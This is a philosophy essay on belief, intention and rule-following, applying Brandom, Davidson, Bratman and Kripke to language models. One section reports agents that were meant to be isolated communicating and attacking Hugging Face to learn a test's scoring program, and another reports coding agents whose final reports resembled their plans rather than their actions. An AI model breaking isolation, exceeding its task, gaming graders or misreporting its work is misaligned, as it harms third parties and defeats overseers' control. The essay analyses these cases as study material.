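Brandom is a functionalist in a broad sense, because he holds that a claim's content consists in its role in a larger system. For him, that system is a social practice, and the role concerns what ought to follow from the claim, not what people in fact infer from it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) quotes his complaint that theories based on regularities may leave no room for the difference between "what is done and what is correct or ought to be done".

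Suppose that Leo, a jeweller's apprentice, always infers that a magnet will pick up anything he takes to be copper. He has done this for years, even when rested and attentive. If the inferences he actually makes determine what he is thinking, this one helps determine it too. When he calls a coin copper, he is then thinking something from which attraction to magnets really does follow, which is not quite the thought that the coin is copper, and he has made no mistake. Brandom can say that by calling the coin copper, Leo commits himself to what follows from its being copper. It does not follow that a magnet will pick it up, so Leo is wrong every time he infers this.

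Defenders of causal role could count only the inferences Leo would make in good conditions. But his conditions are already good, unless "good" includes being well informed about copper, and that assumes his thought is about copper. Lewis could say that Leo's state is the one that plays the usual role of a copper belief in other people, as with the madman's pain. This reply works for one apprentice, but not if everyone reasons as Leo does.

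Perhaps the best reply is that Leo has other dispositions. He would withdraw his conclusion if he tried a magnet, and he would defer to a chemist. These dispositions are also part of the causal role, and they suggest that he is thinking of the same metal as everyone else. Dennett and Davidson can add that an interpreter makes better sense of Leo by attributing to him one false belief about copper than a strange concept of his own. The example therefore does not refute causal theories, but it shows that their defenders have to distinguish the dispositions that reveal the content from those that are errors, without assuming the content. Brandom starts with that distinction, but then has to explain where the "ought" comes from.

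### Whether two people ever share a belief

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection, most fully in *Holism* (1992). Ruth knows that copper roofs turn green and Anil doesn't, so she draws conclusions from "The roof is copper" that he would not. If a thought's whole inferential role fixes its content, they have different thoughts whenever they think about copper, and could never agree or disagree that a coin is copper. Ruth would also get a new concept each time she learned something, so she could never change her mind about the same claim. And no generalisation about people who believe that it is raining would cover two people, since no two people draw all the same conclusions from rain.

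One reply is that only some inferences matter to meaning, such as the one from "copper" to "metal". But W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled line between what is true because of meaning and what is true because of the facts, and Fodor and Lepore agreed.

Harman and Block preferred to say that the contents of people's thoughts only need to be similar. Ruth and Anil share thousands of inferences about copper, which may be enough for conversation and for psychology. Fodor and Lepore answered that we can count shared inferences only if we can already tell that Ruth's thought "it conducts" has the same content as Anil's. That is a fair demand, but perception and action help us meet it in part. When Ruth and Anil reach for the same wire, we can match some of their thoughts before comparing the rest. Block can also say that their thoughts refer to the same metal even if those thoughts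 have different roles.

Brandom can again appeal to what Ruth and Anil hold each other to, rather than to what each happens to infer. Davidson can answer the objection more easily, because his interpreters use the surroundings they share with a speaker to decide what the speaker is thinking about. The objection concerns only content, so it does not affect Lewis's account of what makes a state a belief.

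Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferential roles do not combine as meanings do. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" understands "brown cow". But if someone thinks that brown cows are dangerous, that inference is part of the role of "brown cow" and does not come from the roles of "brown" and "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that this argument relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine discredited, and that language models learn "bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way. This reply misses Fodor and Lepore's point that inferentialists need the distinction to keep the inference about danger out of the meaning of "brown cow", but cannot draw it. Arai and Tsugawa have a better answer in Brandom's view that languages are less compositional than philosophers assume, though anyone who accepts this view has to explain how people understand so many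 new sentences.

### What a model would need

The table sets out what each view requires before it is true that a language model believes the coin is copper.

| View | What must be true of the model | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Evidence about the coin produces an inner state that works with something like desires to produce output | Whether anything in the model does the job of a desire |
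| Harman and Block | The state leads to others such as "it conducts" and tends to prevent "it is zinc" | How much of the human role is needed, especially perception |
| Dennett | Treating the model as a rational agent with this belief predicts what it does | Whether its behaviour is stable enough |
| Davidson | An interpreter can make sense of it as a speaker who knows that beliefs can be false | Whether it has any grasp of being wrong |
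| Schwitzgebel | It is disposed to act, reason and feel as a believer would | Whether it feels anything |

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) stresses that functionalism can't settle whether machines have beliefs until someone specifies the causal role that defines belief. If the role comes from what everyone knows about belief, as Lewis proposed, then agents built on language models are strong candidates, because their developers designed their written records of beliefs and plans to work the way people commonly understand beliefs and plans to work. If the role comes from detailed human psychology, these agents may not qualify, because they are built so differently from humans.

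In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether models have dispositions to act as well as representations. They use Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. They argue that producing only text does not rule out belief, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs. Coding agents also now break a task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails.

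Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this settles the matter. An agent's goals come from a user's prompt, and it usually starts each session with no memory of the last. The source of its goals seems a weak reason for doubt, since an employee's goals often come from her employer. But an employee also has wants that explain why she does what she is told, and it is harder to say what would explain this in a model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in a question's wording changes the answer, no single set of beliefs will explain both answers. They suggest that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model has stable beliefs but does not always report them.

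They have a firmer reply to the suspicion that models are like Block's machine. A network trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, first memorised the answers, so it scored perfectly on the sums it had seen and badly on new ones. Later in training it developed a general method and did well on the new sums too, which a lookup table could not have done.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but its answers respond to what users tell it. They conclude that a model might meet Helton's condition for the beliefs it has at the moment, even if not for what its weights store.

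Schwitzgebel thinks full belief requires consciousness. He doesn't expect people to agree on whether advanced systems are conscious, so he proposes the term *belief\** for having the right dispositions apart from the conscious ones. He also expects people to forget the asterisk. Chalmers similarly uses the term "quasi-beliefs" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. These terms are useful for describing machines, but on Schwitzgebel's theory a system with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

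### Whether a model's answers fit together

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the claim about stability. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment scored higher. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet.

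They then asked whether one number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. They interpreted *z* as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

log-odds(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log-odds(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0.

A higher degree of belief must therefore always make "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would be uninformative, because a single number could encode any behaviour. α and β allow each prompt its own threshold and sharpness.

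For the most capable models, a *z* inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate for areas and styles of question that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models did much worse. Many of them answered yes only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

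This weakens the objection from instability, which rests largely on older models. It is also the kind of evidence that Dennett's view requires. But the tests covered single decisions about yes-or-no questions. A simple program that computed a risk score and compared it with a threshold would fit the formula perfectly, but most people would not say it believed the patient was ill. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

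They also looked at whether the believer is the model or a particular conversation. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage preceded them. Answers given after one passage still helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well. So conversations with one model share much, but not all, of what we might call its beliefs.

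### Role play

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, drew on Dennett to reply that we attribute mental states to other people for a practical reason too, because it lets us predict them without knowing how their brains work.

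Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes without attributing human characteristics to the model. This fits ordinary talk about fiction, since an actor playing Macbeth does not believe he is a king. But the actor has beliefs of his own that explain how he plays the part. The comparison fails if a model has no such beliefs, and if it has them, role play is no reason to deny that it believes things.

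In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes a model's internal state as well as what it says. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and collected false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They measured the models' internal state with truth probes, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also wrote a claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

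After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, a model gave the character's identity 98 per cent of the time. But the period's false claims moved only 0.05 towards "true" on the probe's scale, and the model stood by them only 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which used a written account of the character's outlook and self-descriptions in the character's voice, moved the claims by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time.

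Representationalists will focus on the probes, although Sturgeon and colleagues admit that these may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. For Dennett and Schwitzgebel, how the model answers when challenged matters more. A character that gives up its convictions at the first question lacks much of the pattern that makes someone a believer. After the deeper training, more of that pattern is present, and it is harder to say that the model is only pretending. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats the characters, rather than the models, as the candidates for having minds. It compares them to characters in children's games of pretend, which the players can predict but are sometimes surprised by.

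### Do language models fit inferentialism?

Arai and Tsugawa think that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories based on representation do. Their best evidence is that models learn material inferences, such as the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", from how people use the words. Nobody programs in that inference or a general premise from which it follows by logic. Whatever logical ability a model has also comes from how people use words. This is close to Brandom's idea that logical rules make explicit the inferences people were already making.

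On its own, though, this describes what the model tends to do. This tendency gives the model's word "copper" something like the causal role that Harman and Block described. If the training text had contained Leo's mistake throughout, the model would have learned the mistake just as well.

Arai and Tsugawa find the missing norms in the later stage of training, when people rate the model's answers. They regard a low rating as a sanction and hold that the raters' preferences determine what the model ought to say. They answer the objection that this is only more causation by arguing that participants in a practice can be following norms even though an outside observer sees only dispositions.

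That reply works only if the model is a participant, and the ratings do not show that it is. The parrot's trainer also rewarded some sounds and not others. The fact that raters take some answers to be correct does not settle whether the model takes anything to be correct. Arai and Tsugawa point out that models can now rate one another, but the same question arises for the model doing the rating. Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether models really use concepts in reasoning.

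Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth also conflicts with Brandom's. They argue that if we replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, a model would probably come to "believe" the second sentence. They conclude that truth for a language model depends on consensus between the model and the people it interacts with. But Brandom argues that everyone can be wrong together. On his view, a model that called apples rainbow-coloured would be mistaken even if every rater approved. Brandom also counts perception as part of what gives claims their content. Arai and Tsugawa concede that a model trained only on text does not fit this part of his theory, though one that takes in images might.

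Their account does give the sentence something beyond a causal role. "This coin is copper" belongs to a language whose speakers hold one another to what follows from it, so anyone who reads it in a model's output can ask whether it is true and what it implies. But the same is true of the label that the sorting machine prints.

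## Intention: practical commitment or planning state

An AI agent may write a plan, work through it for hours and report that it has finished. Whether it intended to do what the plan describes depends on what an intention is. Brandom, Davidson and the American philosopher Michael Bratman each give a different account of intention.

### From beliefs to "I shall"

Brandom treats intending, like believing, as a kind of commitment. If Ruth intends to test a coin, she undertakes to make it true that she tests it. Brandom calls this a *practical* commitment.

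Suppose a museum will collect twenty coins from Ruth on Friday morning. On Thursday she reasons, "The results will be ready in time only if I test the coins tonight, so I shall test them tonight." Brandom uses "shall" to mark the conclusion as a practical commitment. In his usage, "I will test them tonight" would only be a prediction, which Anil could also make about her.

Davidson would say that Ruth has left out the premise that she wants the results ready in time. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom replies that the inference is good as it stands. It would fail if she wanted to annoy the museum, but this doesn't show that the opposite desire was a hidden premise, because adding a premise can spoil almost any ordinary inference. On his view, to say that Ruth wants to meet the deadline is to say that a pattern of inferences is good for her, including another from "Only phoning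 the courier will get the results there in time" to "I shall phone the courier".

Other patterns don't depend on what anyone wants. If a bank requires its employees to wear neckties, going to work gives them a reason to put one on. Anyone has a reason not to repeat gossip if repeating it would hurt someone for no purpose. Brandom therefore rejects the view, associated with David Hume, that every reason for acting depends on a desire. He also rejects the view he calls Kantian, that a desire gives a person a reason only if they also acknowledge some obligation.

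Brandom explains how a commitment leads to movement by comparing action with perception. Someone who can see red things reliably responds to them by acknowledging that something is red. An agent reliably responds to acknowledging a commitment by doing what it describes. When evening comes, Ruth's "I shall test the coins tonight" turns into "I shall start now", and she switches on the balance. Brandom presents this account as an update of Kant's idea that rational beings act on a conception of a law.

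Unlike a promise, Ruth's intention to do the testing does not by itself create an obligation to anyone, and she can change her mind without penalty. Until she does, the intention conflicts with a plan to spend the evening at the cinema, and Anil can infer some of her beliefs from seeing her act on it.

### When "I should" does not become "I shall"

Suppose Anil phones Ruth at seven with a spare cinema ticket. She says, "I really should test the coins tonight", but goes to the film. She shows *weakness of will*, because she still thinks that the deadline matters and that only testing tonight will meet it.

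Brandom explains "should" as mainly a word for attributing practical commitments to other people, and "shall" as a word for acknowledging one's own. When Anil says that Ruth should test the coins, he attributes a commitment to her. When Ruth says "I should", she attributes the same commitment to herself, but in this case that doesn't move her to act, as "I shall" would have. Brandom concludes that incompatible intentions are no more mysterious than incompatible claims.

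This fits Ruth's case well, but it is less clear what to say about someone who sincerely declares "I shall" and still goes to the film. Brandom can say that agents, like observers, are reliable without being infallible. If she did this every Thursday, though, we would start to doubt that she had acknowledged anything, and Brandom does not say how many failures that would take. His account of belief left the same question open about Juliet, whose grading did not fit what she said about race.

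### Davidson: the reason that made the difference

Suppose Ruth stays in and tests the coins. She wanted to meet the deadline, and she also wanted an excuse to miss dinner with a tedious cousin. Either desire would make sense of what she did, yet she may have acted on only one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, Davidson thought we can understand how she acted on one and not the other only if explaining an action by a reason is a kind of causal explanation. If Ruth stayed in to avoid her cousin, then her desire to avoid him, together with her belief that work would be an excuse, caused her to stay.

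When Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons cause actions, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning that consensus. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his main argument was that there is no real alternative. Davidson also used beliefs and desires to distinguish what people do intentionally from what they do by accident. In his example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He turns on the light intentionally but alerts the burglar by accident.

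Brandom agrees with Davidson that reasons can be causes, but disagrees that anyone who acts with an intention acts for a reason. Ruth could commit herself on a whim to testing the coins, just as she could commit herself to a claim without evidence. Davidson later explained an intention as a judgment that some action is desirable or ought to be done. Brandom thinks this account is circular and objects that Davidson never said what "desirable" and "ought" mean.

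Davidson himself saw that causation is not enough for intentional action. In a 1973 essay he imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Brandom's requirement that the response be reliable helps with this case, since being unnerved is not a reliable way of carrying out one's plans. But Brandom also says that a person acts *for* a reason only when "proper reasoning" produces her commitment, and "proper" needs explaining as much as Davidson's "in the right way" does.

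### Bratman: plans that settle a question

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman objects that beliefs and desires leave out the important fact that "we are planning creatures." Ruth's beliefs and desires may give her equally good reasons to begin with the balance or the magnet, but she can settle on the balance and arrange the rest of her evening around that choice. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete and that people fill in as they go.

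Ruth's intention to test the coins gives her problems to solve, such as how to get into the laboratory after it closes. It also screens her options, so she can turn down the cinema because it clashes with her plan, without weighing up the whole evening again. And it resists reconsideration, although she ought to think again if the museum cancels the collection. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack built these ideas into a design for a computer agent. The agent's current plans screened out conflicting options by default, but a sufficiently important option could still be considered.

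Richard Holton later used this theory to redefine weakness of will as giving up an intention too easily. If Ruth had simply dropped her plan when Anil phoned, and felt no conflict about it, she would be weak-willed by Holton's standard but not by Brandom's, because she would no longer think she should be testing coins.

Bratman also speaks of commitment. On his theory, a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she should intend the means she thinks necessary to her ends. So he and Brandom agree that intentions involve norms, but they differ over where the norms come from.

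For Bratman, the norms on intentions depend on the purpose of plans. People have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and plans help only if they are mostly consistent, coherent and stable. For Brandom, the incompatibility of two intentions is part of what gives them their content, much as it is with claims, so nobody has to show that avoiding incompatible intentions is useful.

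Bratman's explanation is harder to apply to single cases. Suppose that Ruth plans to be both in the laboratory and at the cinema at eight, and at half past seven the cinema cancels the film. Her inconsistency did no harm, but something was still wrong with her plans. The general usefulness of consistent planning does not obviously explain what was wrong. Bratman could borrow an answer from Millikan, who would say that a heart that skips a beat has failed to perform its function even if no harm results. If the same is true of plans, function can explain Ruth's mistake. Brandom could still object, as he would about the frog, that Ruth does not have to answer for this kind of failure.

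Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons* that an intention requires a person to act unless she repudiates it, but is not itself a reason to act. She may repudiate it without having a reason to. This avoids the problem, which Bratman recognized, that people could make foolish acts reasonable just by deciding on them if intentions were reasons. Broome's view is close to Brandom's view that people can change their minds freely but are committed until they do. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, thinks that philosophers have made too much of intentions, and that theories of practical rationality should be mainly about actions.

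### Agents that work for hours

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory early. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal account of intention as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists what this requires. For example, an agent must believe its goal is possible and track whether its attempts succeed, but it need not intend every side effect it expects. *Proactive AI* (2026) notes that Cohen and Levesque also specified which changes of belief permit an agent to drop a goal.

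Engineers now apply the same ideas to language models. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's intentions are its active plans and queued tool calls. One component selects which goals to adopt, another checks whether conditions still suit the plan, and a third determines when to plan again.

Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new database. It writes a plan to copy the records, check the copies and then switch off the old database. A planning theorist would count this plan as an intention if it plays the same role as Ruth's. The agent should reject a quick way of freeing up space that would delete records it has not yet copied. If the copying fails, it should look for another way to copy the records rather than adopt a new goal. It should also keep to the plan unless something relevant changes. Researchers could test this by editing the stored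 plan. If the agent's later choices don't change to match, the theorist would not count the plan as an intention.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents said they would do with what they did. Of 5,851 recorded sessions with real developers, 2,646 had both an identifiable plan and an identifiable log of actions. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of the steps in their plans. Departing from a plan made no difference to whether a developer later changed the agent's code.

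The agents may still have had intentions, since Bratman expects people to revise their plans, and dropping a step can be sensible. The comparison does not show whether the agents dropped steps for a reason, which is what matters. It also sorts all steps into just six types, such as reading and writing, so it cannot show whether an agent edited the file it had planned to edit or a different one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. A planning theorist can treat this as a fault in the reporting. The finding is more troubling for someone who thinks intentions are commitments, because a person who drops a commitment should be able to say so.

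A commitment theorist would require more of an agent than keeping perfectly to its plans. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* compares commitment to a guarded process that continues unless something triggers a review. A washing machine also continues its cycle unless a sensor stops it, and nobody thinks it has undertaken to wash the clothes. The commitment theorist would ask whether the agent treats leaving the job half done as a failure to do what it took on, and whether it can defend or withdraw the plan when someone objects. Brandom adds that practical reasoning needs beliefs as premises. If the agent cannot judge that the copies are complete, it cannot intend to switch off the old database *because* they are complete.

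### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to a group of AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

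METR based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Other AI agents labelled the motives in that reasoning, and could give one agent several. The labellers found an interest in the scoring program in 97 agents, in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. They judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. The model that did the labelling also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and some of the attackers were copies of that model.

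Davidson would ask which reason caused the agents to join. Most had written down at least two, so counting reasons can't answer this. Rerunning the agents with the scoring program's details available elsewhere would help, by showing whether they still attacked. METR could not do this because it had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. Its conclusion is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about causes, but nobody has tested it by varying those causes.

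Bratman's theory makes it easier to say what the agents intended than why. They did what looks like planning when they divided up work and asked one another to hold off on conflicting steps. One consulted the others about emailing a dataset's owner and seems to have dropped the idea when another agent objected. But METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just hoping to find something useful. On a planning theory, they could still have intended to break in as a step toward whatever they hoped to find.

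Brandom would treat METR's conclusion as filling in a piece of practical reasoning: "Only seeing how the scoring program works will get our answers accepted, so we shall find out how it works." Attributing this reasoning to the agents means treating them as able to undertake commitments, and one exchange seems to support that. An agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", and the first wrote that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. METR did not confirm whether it went ahead. Since the agent had told others it would take part, this resembles a promise more than an intention. A model trained on human writing might also produce these words without treating itself as bound. It would help to know whether the agent would have answered differently if it had never agreed.

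Many of the agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. One agent's reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent acted on its own conclusion, however bad the reasoning, so it did not show weakness of will. An agent that concluded "I should stop" and then continued would be closer to Ruth at the cinema, provided that "I should" expressed a commitment it attributed to itself and did not just repeat the rules of the test.

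## Whether content involves norms at all

Brandom's answers to his rivals usually depend on claims about what people ought to do. On his view, Leo, the apprentice who thinks magnets attract copper, ought not to draw that conclusion, even if he is disposed to. *Normativism* is the thesis that having content, or having a belief, essentially involves being subject to norms. If normativism is false, Brandom may have described what people do with contentful claims without explaining what gives those claims their content.

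Most of the recent debate starts from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presents an argument that struck him when he read Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He does not claim that Wittgenstein would have put it the same way.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ruth has never added numbers as large as 57. Anil asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5 if she wanted to use "plus" as she always had. He suggests that she had been using the word for a different function, *quus*:

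*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum Ruth has ever done fits both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what fact about Ruth makes it true that she meant plus. He accepts the arithmetic and allows that she remembers her past perfectly, but if there is no such fact, she has no past meaning to remember. He would also deny that there is a fact about what she means now, since the same problem will arise tomorrow about today's use.

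Kripke requires an answer both to pick out one function from all those that fit Ruth's past use and to show why she *ought* to say 125.

Ruth might reply that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles. If she explains "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

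A more promising reply is that Ruth meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if asked. The first of Kripke's three objections is that Ruth's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. A function that matches addition for every sum she could manage, and gives 5 for the rest, fits all her dispositions. We might say that she would give the right answer if she had a larger brain and a longer life, but nobody knows what she would say then, and she might go mad. If we add that she would carry out her intention to *add*, we have assumed what we were trying to explain.

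His second objection concerns people who make systematic mistakes. Suppose that someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing a function other than addition. Leo raised the same difficulty for causal theories.

Kripke thinks that a third objection to the dispositional view underlies most of the others. We can predict what Ruth will say from her dispositions, but we should be able to work out what she ought to say from what she meant. In his words, "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive".

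### Why a machine does not help

Ruth might point to her calculator and say that by "plus" she means the function it computes. Kripke considers this reply too, and objects that the calculator is as finite as she is and can break. If it displays 5 for 68 + 57, we will say that it has malfunctioned, but only because we take it to be a machine for adding. If it is a machine for quadding, it is working correctly.

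Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, makes this point about mechanical parts. A machine with a stuck gear could be correctly following an eccentric program, under which a gear that turned freely would be the fault. We therefore can't determine the function from the machine alone. We have to know what its designer intended, but the sceptic was asking about intentions. Burgess points out that dictionaries define "function" as either what is natural to a thing or what someone intends it for. A calculator's function is clearly of the second kind. Explaining minds by their functions requires the first kind, which Millikan's history of selection would supply.

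Something like Kripke's example has turned up in language models. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained on sums up to a certain length got nearly all sums of that length right, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier research let the models handle longer sums, but none removed the collapse.

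Barman and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not learned the rule for addition. They argue that accuracy should have fallen gradually if the models had learned the rule and were only short of memory or precision. That is a reasonable inference about what the models compute, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question. We can describe these models either as adding but failing on long sums, or as computing a quus-like function perfectly. We can call their answers to long sums wrong only because the researchers wanted addition. Even a model that got every test right wouldn't settle the question, because it would have passed only finitely many tests.

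### Rules and regularities

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom uses considerations like Kripke's to argue for norms that nobody has stated. He argues against two other explanations of what makes a use of a word correct.

Some correct uses of a word cannot depend on stated rules, because rules can themselves be applied correctly or incorrectly. A laboratory manual might say, "Call a metal copper if it passes these tests," but a chemist can misapply that rule. If a further rule has to determine whether she applied the first one correctly, she can misapply that one too, and so on without end. Kant saw this problem when he called judgment a talent that no school can teach.

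The other explanation is that a correct use is one that fits a regularity in what people do. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then 13. Her sequence breaks the pattern "add 2" but fits the pattern "add 2 up to 10, then add 3". Whatever she writes next will fit some regularity, so we can call it a mistake only if we have already chosen the regularity she ought to continue.

Brandom concludes that the basic norms are implicit in practice. People treat some moves as right and others as wrong, for example by correcting a child, before anyone can say what the rule is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), W. V. Quine accepted in 1935 that speakers could not have adopted all their linguistic conventions explicitly, but he warned that a merely implicit convention might be an "idle label" that explains nothing.

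That worry is serious because people have corrected one another only a finite number of times, so a sceptic can ask why their corrections enforce plus and not quus. Brandom can decline to answer in norm-free terms, because he does not claim to derive the norms from anything free of norms. Kripke's Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about Ruth that makes her mean plus. He says we may assert that she means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough. Both responses appeal to a community, and we still need to explain how its members could create a norm.

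Both also assume that the difference between right and wrong uses of a word is a difference between what people ought and ought not to say, which anti-normativists deny.

### From "correct" to "ought"

The best-known argument for normativism about meaning comes from a 1989 paper by Paul Boghossian. Applied to Ruth, it goes as follows.

1. When Ruth uses the word "copper", it means copper.
2. So she applies it correctly to a thing if and only if the thing is copper.
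3. If applying a word to a thing is correct, she ought to do so, and if it is incorrect, she ought not to.
4. So she ought to apply "copper" to a thing if and only if it is copper.

The "ought" in the conclusion seems to come only from the meaning of the word. If so, any theory of meaning that mentions only causes and dispositions is incomplete.

Almost everyone accepts the second step, so the dispute is about the third. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that "correct" may only sort uses into true and false here. The fact that a machine sorts coins into British and foreign does not imply that anyone should prefer one kind. Similarly, the fact that "copper" is true of some coins and false of others does not imply that Ruth should say anything.

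Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and says "That's a horse." What she says is false, but she has chosen the right word for what she believes. Her mistake is about the animal, and it is hard to find a rule about the word "horse" that she has broken.

Ruth often ought to say "copper" only of copper, for example when she wants to tell Anil the truth. Wikforss compares a word's meaning to the weather, which can determine whether someone ought to take a coat. That doesn't make the weather normative, because the "ought" depends on what the person wants. There may also be rules against asserting what one does not believe, but Wikforss regards these as rules for *asserting*. A liar breaks them while using every word with its ordinary meaning, because the lie wouldn't work otherwise.

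The conclusion is also too demanding. If Ruth ought to apply "copper" to everything that is copper, she has a duty to label every copper pipe and wire in the world. One could weaken the conclusion to say that she ought to apply "copper" to a thing *only if* it is copper. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that, taken literally, this requires almost nothing. It implies that Ruth has no duty to call a steel coin copper, but not that she has a duty not to call it copper.

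### How far the replies go

Daniel Whiting replaces "ought" with "may". On his version, Ruth *may* apply "copper" to a thing if and only if it is copper. This does not require her to do the impossible, but it still forbids her to call steel copper. Hattiangadi objects that Ruth has no obligation to use the word correctly if neither she nor her audience cares about the truth. Whiting answers that misusing it would still violate an obligation, though not a serious one. His change removes the impossible duty but does not help with the third step, because someone who thinks that "correct" only sorts uses into true and false will deny that it gives permission, just as she denied that it creates a duty.

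Allan Gibbard holds that "correct" is normative by its meaning. He later developed the view that statements about meaning are normative too, so that saying what "copper" means is partly saying how to use it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* points out that Gibbard thinks only the concept of meaning is normative, not the property it picks out. An anti-normativist could accept much of this, because it concerns what we are doing when we say that Ruth means copper and leaves open whether ordinary facts about her make the statement true.

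Jaroslav Peregrin defends a position closer to Brandom's in a paper in Amoretti, Penco and Pitto (2009), *Towards an Analytic Pragmatism*. He agrees that no rule of English requires us to say "horse" whenever we meet one. He thinks the rules guide us by setting limits, so that anyone who points at a horse, for example, ought not to deny that it is a horse. Hattiangadi had objected that a rule to apply "horse" only to horses would fit a word that meant *brown horse* equally well. Peregrin replies that other rules distinguish the two meanings, because we may infer "This is a horse" from "This is a brown horse" but not the reverse.

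This is a good answer to Hattiangadi's objection, and it shows why Brandom needs rules of inference as well as rules for applying words to things. But it doesn't show that we need rules at all, because an anti-normativist can say that "This is a brown horse" cannot be true unless "This is a horse" is true, without saying what anyone may infer.

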